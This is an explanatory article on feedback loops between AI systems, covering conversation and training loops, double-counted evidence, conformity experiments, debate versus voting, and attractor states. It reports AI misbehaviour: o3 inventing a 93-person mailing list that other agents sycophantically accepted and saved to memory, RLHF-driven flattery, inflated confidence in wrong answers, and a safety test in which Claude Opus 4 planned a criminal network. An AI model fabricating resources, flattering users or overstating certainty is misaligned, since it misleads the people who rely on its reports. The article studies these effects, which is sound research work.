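# Feedback loops between AI systems that talk and train without human input

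## What a feedback loop between AI systems is

A feedback loop is a process whose output comes back as its input. It can amplify a change, as when a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls, or dampen it, as when a thermostat keeps a room near one temperature. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, form a feedback loop when one model's text becomes the input of another, whose reply goes back to the first. This happens when models converse or work on a task together and, more slowly, when developers train models on text or ratings that models produced. In both cases, claims, habits and phrases pass from model to model, and nothing new enters from outside the loop unless a person or an instrument adds it.

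A small case from 2025 has most of the parts of a feedback loop. In the AI Village, a public project of the research initiative AI Digest, models from several companies share a group chat and work towards a common goal, each on its own computer. That spring the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's model o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four models in the chat then spent four days trying to recover the contacts.

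In an exchange between just two models, the loop can start when model A writes that a contact list exists. Model B replies with something that presupposes the list, such as a file name or a plan for the invitations. At A's next turn, the conversation contains two mentions of the list, and nothing marks the second as a consequence of the first. A treats B's reply as support and continues as if the list were an established fact, although neither model has any new evidence about it.

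An exchange is a *closed loop* when each system's only input is what the systems have produced. *Outside information* is anything entering the exchange that the systems did not produce and cannot change by making claims about it, such as a measurement or a person's correction. A mail server's log with no trace of 93 addresses would have been outside information, and it would have given A a reason to drop the claim. Talking with B could not have given A such a reason. Sonnet's file was real, but it was not outside information because one of the agents had put it there.

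The Village was not closed in this strict sense. Visitors could post in the chat, and several repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed. The agents kept searching anyway, so outside information has to outweigh what is already in the conversation. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers' review of the year, Tekofsky attributes the spread of the false belief to sycophantic agreement, the tendency of models to go along with whoever they are talking to, and says the belief wasted more than eight hours. The same review calls events in the Village existence proofs rather than controlled measurements, and notes that a later model, GPT-5.2, had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. The episode therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that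 the Village has since grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight.

### Models, instances, agents

A language model takes text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. The text it works from, called its *context*, includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents someone has added. The model's response to that context depends on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and do not change during ordinary use.

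Two *instances* of a model are two runs of the same weights on separate contexts. If the weights favour some mistake, both instances are liable to make it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. Using different models only partly solves this problem, because their training data overlap heavily. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of shared failures and biases among agents built on a small number of similar models.

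An *agent* is a model that can keep notes and use tools, for example to run a search, send an email, or execute a program. A model's *belief* here means what it asserts and acts on, with no claim about inner experience. The Village agents believed in the mailing list in this sense, because they wrote about it and spent days looking for it. Researchers often measure belief by asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which is convenient but somewhat unreliable. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models write private reasoning next to their confidence ratings and found that the two did not always match.

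Most chatbots have also gone through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which has three steps:

1. People compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to those choices, that is, a second model that gives any output a score for how well people would like it.
3. They train the language model towards outputs that score highly.

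People take part only in the first step. In the third, the language model can produce any number of new outputs, and a reward model trained to imitate human choices scores them. If the people in the first step tended to prefer flattering outputs, the reward model can learn that preference, and the third step then rewards flattery on prompts that no person saw.

### Two loops under one word

"Feedback" covers two processes, and they leave their effects in different places.

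In the *conversation loop* the weights stay fixed and the context changes. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, puts it in symbols. In round $t$, agent $i$ produces the output

$$y_i^{(t)} = f_i\big(x,\; C_i^{(t)},\; \theta_i\big), \qquad C_i^{(t)} = \bigcup_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} y_j^{(t-1)}$$

where $x$ is the question, $\theta_i$ stands for the agent's weights, and the context $C_i^{(t)}$ consists of the previous outputs of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$, the agents whose messages it can read. Neither $x$ nor $\theta_i$ carries a round number. The question is the same in round five as in round one, and so are the weights, so whatever changes between rounds (apart from the randomness with which models pick their words) must come through $C$. The formula is a little kinder than practice, because the context in a live chat usually holds the whole transcript,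 including the agent's own earlier messages, and a claim that someone made once stays in view.

In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) removed repeated false messages from recorded conversations and asked the same agents the question again. False answers fell from 58% to 2%, as expected if the agents' context was causing the errors.

A conversation's effect ends with its context unless someone or something stores it, which agents routinely do. The Village agents came to believe that their sign-up form had received responses which were then lost. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces a chat message in which the organiser told them that one of them had probably made this up "and then you all recorded it to your memory". A note like this carries over into a fresh context, often without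 any sign of where the claim came from.

In the *training loop*, the agents' weights change. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with no people in it. A group of agents with joint weights $\Theta_t$ produces a batch of text. A filter, which depends only on the agents' current state, may discard some of it. Training then adjusts each agent to make the remaining text as probable as possible, which gives the new joint weights $\Theta_{t+1}$. Behaviour missing from the batch isn't directly reinforced in that round, so an uncommon habit, such as a rare refusal, can fade because the sample missed it.

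Wang and colleagues also give an exact condition for such a system to be isolated from an outside standard $\pi^*$, which in their case is the spread of outputs that people would regard as safe:

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \pi^*) = P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t)$$

Given the current weights, in other words, knowing the standard would not improve anyone's prediction of the next weights. This is the closed loop again, now for training. A filter that the agents run on their own output leaves the system isolated, however strict it is. A person who reads the batch and strikes out the bad items breaks the isolation. From the condition a standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, yields

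$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the standard. In an isolated system that quantity cannot grow.

Wang and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but the inequality alone does not support that. It has a "less than or equal" sign, so the loss in any round may be zero. It also covers only information about something outside the system, so the agents may still get better at working out the consequences of what they already have. The inequality does support the narrower claim that once an isolated system has lost information about the outside standard, it can recover it only by luck.

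Damage from a training loop usually lasts longer than damage from a conversation loop. A conversation that goes wrong affects those who read it, while training that goes wrong affects every later conversation with the model, including those with people who had no part in the loop, and deleting a message will not undo it. The two loops can also connect when developers train a new model on text that includes older models' conversations. A temporary habit from one of those conversations can then become a lasting part of the new model's weights.

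### What a person supplies

A person in either loop may contribute facts, disagreement, a purpose, and a demand for output they can understand. These usually come together. For example, a user who asks a question, objects to the answer and says "I don't follow" has provided most of them. But a loop can lack one and still have the others, and each absence typically causes a different kind of failure.

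Without a supply of facts from outside the loop, errors go uncorrected and details get lost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions about the article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This happened without anyone arguing for a falsehood, because the model worked from the previous version each time, without access to the original.

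The Village agents failed to disagree with one another, and having people involved does not guarantee disagreement either. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts how OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users clicked. According to OpenAI, the change weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The people in that training loop supplied plenty of approval, which is a poor substitute for correction.

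A purpose gives a conversation a direction and a stopping point. When nobody provides one, the models' own tendencies shape the conversation. In the best-known example, two instances of Claude Opus 4 talking freely end up expressing mutual gratitude and using spiritual language. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish, two researchers at Claude's developer Anthropic, report that a prompt steering the models towards something else is enough to prevent this. The prompt doesn't need to contain any new facts or objections.

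The demand to be understood is the easiest of the four to overlook, because people make it just by being present. A reader who has to act on a message will ask what an odd abbreviation means, and people who compare outputs in training will tend to mark down the one they can't read. If there is no human reader, or if training rewards only a correct final answer, wording can drift without penalty. An automatic test can therefore supply plenty of facts without encouraging plain language.

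### Four outcomes that need not come together

Describing models as "reinforcing each other" conflates at least four results: greater certainty, convergence on a topic or style, falling diversity, and language that people cannot read. Any of these can occur without the others.

AI systems that debate each other can become more confident without coming any closer to agreement. Prasad and Nguyen staged 60 policy debates between ten models from 2024 and 2025, assigned them opposite sides, and privately asked each debater after each of its three speeches how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the closing one. Only one side can win, so the two estimates in a debate should add up to 100%, but by the end they added up to about 167% on average. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt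 also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50% to 57.1%. Arguing with an opponent did not make the debaters less confident, perhaps because they used its speeches mostly as material for their next rebuttal.

Convergence is movement towards a common topic or manner, and speakers can share a manner while arguing opposite cases. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves on controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy for the proposition and one against. They represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and subtracted the effect of the topic. The debates started near one another, but each model's debates ended in a separate region. Each model had converged on its characteristic way of talking, and the models had become less like each other.

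Falling diversity, a narrowing of the whole range of what a population of models produces, therefore needs its own measurement. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, measured diversity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered accounts. The average content of a day's posts soon became almost identical from one day to the next, but this is weak evidence of convergence. With tens of thousands of posts a day, the average would stay the same even if the posts were unrelated, as long as the mix did not change. Individual posts remained dissimilar, new phrases kept replacing old ones, and agents barely adapted to those they interacted with. These findings count against the idea that models need only read each other in large numbers to start thinking alike. Li and colleagues suggest that how an agent develops on Moltbook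 depends mainly on its underlying model or its initial prompt.

Unreadable language is a separate problem from overconfidence and inaccurate records. The debaters whose confidence rose to 83% as they argued gave structured speeches that anyone can follow. But two agents that log the same kind of delivery a thousand times might shorten "arrived, one box damaged" to a couple of letters. Their records could stay accurate and their confidence modest, yet a person who opened the log wouldn't know what had happened to the boxes.

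## How two models reinforce each other without new evidence

Two models can become nearly certain of a claim without new evidence if each treats the other's statements as independent evidence, even though those statements partly repeat its own earlier claim. The calculation below illustrates the effect of this mistake over six turns. It does not measure any real model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

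The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 2 to 1 mean a probability of about 67%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a reasoner multiplies its current odds by the strength of each new, independent piece of evidence. The strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

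Suppose models A and B are discussing whether a hall is free on Saturday, and both start from even odds. A has seen a web page that favours the hall being free by 2 to 1. B has seen no evidence and adopts A's odds, which is reasonable. From then on, each multiplies its own odds by the odds the other last stated.

| Turn | Speaker | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | the web page | 2 to 1 | 67% |
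| 2 | B | adopts A's odds | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | A | 2 × 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 | B | 2 × 4 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | A | 4 × 8 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 6 | B | 8 × 32 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The odds are powers of 2 with exponents 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each exponent is the sum of the two before it, so the exponents grow by a factor of about 1.6 per turn. Two turns later, B would state odds of about two million to one. The web page still supports only 67% confidence, because pages like it mislead one time in three. If many such conversations stopped at the exponent 8, the two models would be 99.6% sure at the end of each one and wrong in a third of them.

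The trouble begins at turn 3, when A counts B's "2 to 1" as news. To avoid it, each model has to pass on what its odds rest on as well as the odds themselves. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of evidence that have reached A and B, directly or by report, and $L(e)$ is the strength of item $e$, then both should hold

$$\text{odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_{e \,\in\, E_A \cup E_B} L(e)$$

Evidence that both models have counts only once. Here both have only the web page, so the odds stay at 2 to 1 however long they talk. If B had also phoned the caretaker and got an answer that independently favoured the claim 3 to 1, one exchange would take both models to 6 to 1, or 86%. So conversation can justify higher confidence, but only until the models have shared all their evidence.

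Language models don't normally combine evidence by multiplying odds, and their messages rarely list the sources of their claims. As with the AI Village's mailing list, a repeated claim comes back with nothing to show where it started. Paraphrasing makes this worse because a reworded claim looks like a second report.

### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

Tracking sources works only if the sources are independent. Instances of one model may not be, even if they never communicate, since they are prone to *shared errors*, mistakes that two systems both make because they have the same weights, training data or sources.

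Another invented example shows how shared errors make agreement weaker evidence. Two instances each answer yes-or-no questions correctly two times in three. If they err independently, both are right in 4 cases out of 9 and both are wrong in 1, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose that on half of the questions the second instance always gives the same answer as the first. Both are then right in 5 cases out of 9 and wrong in 2, so the odds when they agree fall to 2.5 to 1. The second instance's agreement now raises the probability of a correct answer only from 67% to 71%. If the instances always gave the same answer, adding a hundred more would leave the probability at 67%.

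Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent voters. For $n$ voters whose correctness has an average correlation $\rho$, a common formula is $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$, so three voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tracks this kind of number through twelve rounds of debate, separately for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, on questions the agents initially disagreed about. Repeated debate lowered it, so the agents' answers were most useful as independent evidence before they had talked. After three rounds, the majority answer was only slightly more accurate than the initial vote, and unanimous wrong answers were more common than when the models reflected without debating.

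Instances of a model can also share a bias that appears only when they interact. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had populations of agents settle on one of two words, such as "short" or "tall". The larger the population, the more predictable the winner, and above a certain size the same word won every time the population reached consensus. For Llama with "short" and "tall", two agents were enough, while for Qwen with "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in populations of around 10,000. A single Qwen instance showed no preference within any of the pairs, but groups of Qwen agents did, so testing one instance would have missed the bias.

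Shared leanings can be correct. Ko and Geiping cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which agents leaned strongly towards the scientific consensus because of their common training data and RLHF. But when ten such agents agree that the climate is warming, their agreement provides little more evidence than one agent's answer.

### Small habits and the loop gain

Topics and mannerisms aren't claims with odds, so they need a different model, and this one too is only an illustration. Let $x_t$ be how far a conversation leans towards some habit at turn $t$, for instance paying compliments, with 0 as the ordinary level. Each reply passes on part of the lean that it finds in the conversation and adds a small push of its own:

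$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + b$$

The *loop gain* $g$ is the factor by which a bias in one turn carries over to the next, and $b$ is the push that the model gives in every reply. Take $g = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, starting from 0. The first reply leans by 0.05. After ten turns the lean is 0.33, after twenty it is 0.44, and it settles where a turn no longer changes it, at

$$x^* = \frac{b}{1-g} = \frac{0.05}{0.1} = 0.5$$

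or ten times the bias. Someone who tested the model on single replies would find the 0.05 and could reasonably ignore it.

If something outside the exchange pulls each turn 20% of the way back towards 0, as a person mildly impatient with compliments might, the rule becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.8\,(0.9\,x_t + 0.05) = 0.72\,x_t + 0.04$, which settles at $0.04/0.28$, or about 0.14. This fairly weak correction removes more than two thirds of the lean because it acts on every turn. A single complete correction does less in the long run. If the uncorrected conversation is reset to 0 once, it climbs back to 0.33 within ten turns.

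When $g$ is exactly 1, the lean grows by 0.05 every turn. When $g$ is above 1, the lean never settles. With $g = 1.1$, it reaches 2.9 after twenty turns, and each increase is larger than the one before, so even a tiny initial bias eventually dominates. The 20% correction would still make the lean settle at about 0.33, because $0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$ is below 1. In general, removing a share $k$ of the lean each turn is enough to make it settle if $(1-k)\,g < 1$.

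The lean in a real conversation can't grow without limit, because a reply can't consist of more than 100% compliments. With a gain above 1, the growth has to level off at some point, and the conversation ends up stuck near an extreme. Ko and Geiping mention an explanation of this type, from Alexander (2025), for the spiritual talk between Claude instances. In this explanation, each instance returns a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies. This fits the behavior, but so would other explanations, and the numbers 0.9 and 0.05 are invented for this example.

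### Majorities among agents with nothing to go on

One group of experiments comes close to measuring a loop gain. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) studies what agents do when they have no evidence and can see only what the others have chosen.

The preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) describes how three researchers tested ten GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2023 and 2024, using groups of agents that all ran the same model. They gave half of the agents in a group one meaningless option and half the other. Then they repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody asked them to agree. Because models strongly preferred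 "yes" to "no", the researchers labelled the options k and z instead and kept swapping the letters.

If $N_+$ agents support the first option and $N_-$ the second in a group of $N$, the group's average opinion is $m = (N_+ - N_-)/N$. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. The probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ is the *majority force*. At $\beta = 0$ the agent tosses a coin, and at very large values it always joins the majority. With a group split 60 to 40 and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives an agent a 60% chance of siding with the majority, so on average the split reproduces itself. With $\beta = 3$ the chance is 77%, and the majority grows as agents take their turns. Near an even split, then, $\beta$ works as the loop gain of a small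 lead, with the same critical value of 1, and the flat ends of the curve supply the limit that the straight-line model lacks.

A majority force $\beta$ above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily unanimity. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that unanimity requires $\beta$ to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents $N$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Because $\beta$ tends to fall as groups grow, most models have a critical size beyond which the expected time to consensus becomes impractically long. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o, and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no such limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

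De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model followed the same mathematical law, but the preprint makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fitted the curve badly and tended to go slightly against small majorities. The models are also old, and an agent that reads a list of letters isn't weighing anyone's reasons. The lack of reasons is useful for testing whether agreement can arise without evidence, because when 1,000 instances agree on k, the only cause is a chance imbalance that they amplified.

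Models can reasonably settle on the same answer without new evidence when the choice is arbitrary. A group that has to pick one of two file formats for its notes is better off picking either than arguing. The important question is whether models also influence each other toward agreement when one answer is better.

### When the majority is wrong

Two follow-up preprints, not the *Science Advances* study itself, are the source of the findings on wrong answers and unsafe values that news reports have linked to that study, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026), by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, is the preprint on wrong answers. It borrows from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to judge the length of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given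 a wrong answer. Dolan reports that models that did excellently on a simple visual test when alone began to give wrong answers confidently under the same kind of group pressure.

For values, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the group experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions that mean something, from gun control to cats and dogs. The formula needs one more term:

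$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}$$

Here $h$ is the model's own bias towards the first opinion, in the same units as the group's lead. A model with $h = 0.2$ is undecided when the group stands 60 to 40 against its preference. If $\beta$ is above 1 and $h$ is small enough, a group that starts on the side its models are biased against can stay there. For $\beta = 2$, the critical bias is about 0.27, above which the group returns to the opinion its models prefer.

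Fifty instances of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always ended up supporting self-identification. When 90% of them started out supporting biological sex classification, virtually every run ended with that position. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model returned to renewables from any starting point. Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender pair either. Based on the fitted values, Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on over 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini on about 60%, and ChatGPT, for which the researchers used the small GPT-5 Mini, on about 30%.

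The researchers also added stubborn agents, which never change their minds, and later removed them. Adding 35 to a group of 50 ordinary agents tipped the group's opinion on the gender question, and the change lasted after they were removed, even though no agent remembered them. Even 225 had no lasting effect on the energy question. The researchers calculate that in the most vulnerable cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group would be enough to tip it.

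This is good evidence that a group can hold a position its members would not have reached from an even start. The phrase "unsafe values" goes further than this evidence supports. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of the position it reaches from a balanced start. That can happen over cats and dogs, and choosing between two labels on a list isn't a harmful act. The agents received no reasons for either view and could not give any.

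On questions with right answers, the influence of a wrong majority varies widely with the type of question. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Each model answered alone and was then told that several peers had all chosen a different answer. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.8% of cases on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, and in 71.0% of cases when they had to recall a fact without being given options.

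Yet *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran a text version of Asch's experiment and found almost no conformity to a unanimous wrong majority in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B started to conform, presumably because it recognised the study and reproduced its famous result. The same problem could affect any study of conformity in models, since a model trained on accounts of Asch's experiment may be reproducing the behaviour they describe. The near-zero conformity also conflicts with the result of Bellina and colleagues, possibly because the tasks or the models differed.

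A model can check its answer to a perceptual question because everything it needs is in front of it. But when it tries to recall a fact, such as the year of a treaty, it has only a vague inclination to weigh against the answers of several confident peers. Deferring to them isn't obviously foolish, but if they are wrong, the model adopts their mistake.

A model's size also seems to affect how readily it conforms. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed a model among seven peers and varied how many of them sided with it against the wrong answer. With no allies, models of up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) conformed in 27.8% of cases, and those of 27 billion or more in 7.1%. Each ally lowered the large models' rate further. A single ally made no difference to the small models, which apparently went by how many peers gave each answer. Their rate fell only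 as the wrong answer became outnumbered, from 25.2% with two allies to 3.5% with four. De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite trend, with more capable models following majorities more closely, but their agents had no knowledge that could have counted against the majority. A capable model may well follow the majority more readily when it has no relevant knowledge and less readily when it knows the answer.

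Agents can also misjudge the majority, because conforming hides disagreement. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) put agents with a private dissenting belief into group conversations. The agents conformed even when they were not told to fit in or that the others were supportive. Afterwards, the researchers asked them privately what share of the group was opposed. The true share was 80%, and the agents' estimates were 14 to 38 percentage points too low, depending on the model. This is a form of double counting, because each agent's silence was treated by the others as evidence of agreement.

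### Does talking make the answers better?

Researchers first had agents debate one another to make them more accurate. In *multi-agent debate*, several instances answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again, usually for a few rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer. The best-known early study is *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* by Du and colleagues. Ko and Geiping summarise it as showing that debate can make models more factually accurate than a single agent.

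That comparison changes two things, because a debate adds both more answers and a discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated them by also taking a vote before the discussion. They used five instances of a small model and seven sets of test questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' responses.

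| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debating Llama agents did beat a single agent, as Du and colleagues would have expected, but voting without debate did better. When Qwen agents did arithmetic, the first vote was right 99% of the time, but the vote after five rounds of debate was right only 67% of the time. Individual Qwen agents often made mistakes, but they made different ones, which a vote is good at removing. Once the agents have read each other's answers, their mistakes are more alike, so voting removes fewer of them.

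Choi and colleagues explain why discussion added so little by modeling it as a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. An example is a gambler's money when betting on fair coin tosses. It may rise or fall a lot, but more play doesn't raise it on average.

In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and in every round the agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for each neighbour who gave it. Say the correct answer has weight 2 and the wrong ones together weight 1, so the agent gives the correct answer two times in three. It hears five neighbours with the same chances. On average 3.33 of them give the correct answer, and the new share is $(2 + 3.33)/(3 + 5) = 0.667$, exactly what it was. In a lucky round all five are right and the share rises to 0.875. In an unlucky one only one is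 right, and it drops to 0.375. The result is precise about its condition: it holds if the neighbours' average belief in the correct answer equals the agent's own. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{beliefs at } t\,] = p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's belief in the correct answer after round $t$.

Choi and colleagues point out the link to Pólya's urn, in which each ball drawn is put back together with another of the same colour. The expected proportion of red balls stays the same, but in any one urn the early draws push the proportion towards some value, where it gradually settles. The total weight in the agent's belief grows in the same way, from 3 to 8 to 13, so each further round moves the belief less. The agent becomes more certain in the sense that it is harder to shift, but its average chance of being right has not changed. This certainty comes from double counting, since the agent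 treats every answer in every round as a fresh observation, including answers that its own earlier ones influenced. The martingale and the runaway odds at the start of this section are therefore compatible.

The theory's weak point is that its agents count each other's answers but ignore the reasoning behind them. In a real debate, one agent may present a proof that another can recognize as valid even though it could not have found it. Agents would then switch to correct answers more often than to wrong ones, and the expected belief in the truth would rise. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme version by preventing any agent that had given the correct answer from changing it. Qwen's average after five rounds of debate rose to 82.9%, well above the plain vote. But the experimenters had to look up the correct answers to do this, so the gain came from outside information. When they used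 the majority answer instead of the answer key, debate improved, though Qwen still scored lower than it had with the vote before the debate.

What agents say to each other also seems to matter in practice. In Choi's own tests, agents given different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, answered 84.2% of medical questions correctly after two rounds, compared with 82.4% for a vote. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that agents checking claims in the WiCE dataset were right 83.6% of the time when they could see the full history of earlier rounds and 78.8% when they couldn't. The study of 23 open-weight models found that most ways of making a model resist wrong peers also made it less likely to accept correction from peers that were right. Asking the model to reason was the exception, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. One would expect discussion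 to help in those subjects, because the model can test a claim instead of trusting the peer that made it.

For general use, later evidence mostly supports Choi and colleagues. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that adding agents generally helped, but that accuracy fluctuated or levelled off with more rounds of debate, and even declined slightly on one set of mathematics problems. Extra rounds mostly repeat attempts the agents have already made, whereas adding agents brings in separate ones.

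### Confidence measured apart from accuracy

If agents count the same evidence repeatedly, their confidence should rise whether or not they are right. Several experiments from 2026 record confidence and correctness separately. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 5.5 points over discussions that ended in a correct answer and by 10.5 points over those that ended in a wrong one. Confidence in the wrong answers finished at nearly 90%, not far below confidence in the correct ones. Agents that switched answers also became more confident, even when they ended up wrong.

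This is mild compared with the example of the hall. A rise from about 80% to 90% changes the odds from 4:1 to 9:1, whereas two agents at 80% who multiplied their odds would reach 16:1, or 94%, after a single exchange. The models' confidence rises, as double counting predicts, but by much less than in the worst case. This may be partly because they start out so confident that there is little room left. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes an extreme case in which debating instances of the model Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 on a set of hard arithmetic problems and got 14.4% of the answers right.

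A rise in confidence during debate doesn't prove that the debate caused it, since a model might also grow more confident by answering the same question twice. *The Cost of Consensus* therefore includes agents that revise their answers alone. Confidence is informative when agents are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this gap was smaller after debate than after solitary revision. For Llama on the hard arithmetic, it was 7.4 points after debate and 9.3 after solitary revision. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every member reported exactly the same confidence, so agents could not have used it to decide whose answer to trust.

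In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with being correct. Answers with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, and those above 0.9 only about 58%. But debate did make confidence slightly more informative. The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one rose from 53.5% in the first round to 60.6% in the second, where 50% would be guesswork. The two findings can both be true if reconsidering an answer helps somewhat and reconsidering it alone helps more.

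Better-calibrated agents might know when to defer to each other. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training for this purpose, in which agents rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and earn a reward for answering correctly and rating their confidence accurately. Such agents could inflate each other's confidence less when they talk without outside input, but someone must know the right answers during training to compute the reward.

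## What models do when left to talk to each other

Debates and votes give models a question to answer. When two models have to choose their own subject, their conversations often settle into an *attractor state*, a pattern of talk that they reach from many different starting points. Researchers have looked for these states mainly in *self-play*, where two instances of the same model interact, and less often in *mixed-play*, where two different models do.

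### Claude Opus 4 with itself

Anthropic described the best-known attractor in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is the long test report that a developer publishes with a new model.) Testers connected two instances and gave them only a short prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence, always warmly and enthusiastically. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or blank messages. The instances borrowed mostly from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions and almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

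Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it emerged without intentional training for it. In a sample of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji were much less evenly spread. Only 16.5% of the conversations contained the spiral emoji, and one of them contained it 2,725 times, about nine tenths of the total.

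The 90–100% figure is the share of conversations that turned to consciousness, which happened early on. Anthropic says only that "most" reached the spiritual ending. People often misquote the figure. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum post about possible explanations, gives roughly 100% for the bliss state itself, and Ko and Geiping also apply the figure to the whole progression.

When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. These last phases therefore depend on the set-up as well as the model. If a program keeps requesting replies after both instances have said goodbye, they have little left to send except more goodbyes.

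Opus 4 reached spiritual bliss less often when it had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions still reached that state within 50 turns. In one of them, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with money laundering and dead drops, and ended with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate. Bowman and Fish remarked that a prompt steering the models elsewhere is enough to prevent the spiritual talk. This is therefore true of most conversations, but not of all long ones.

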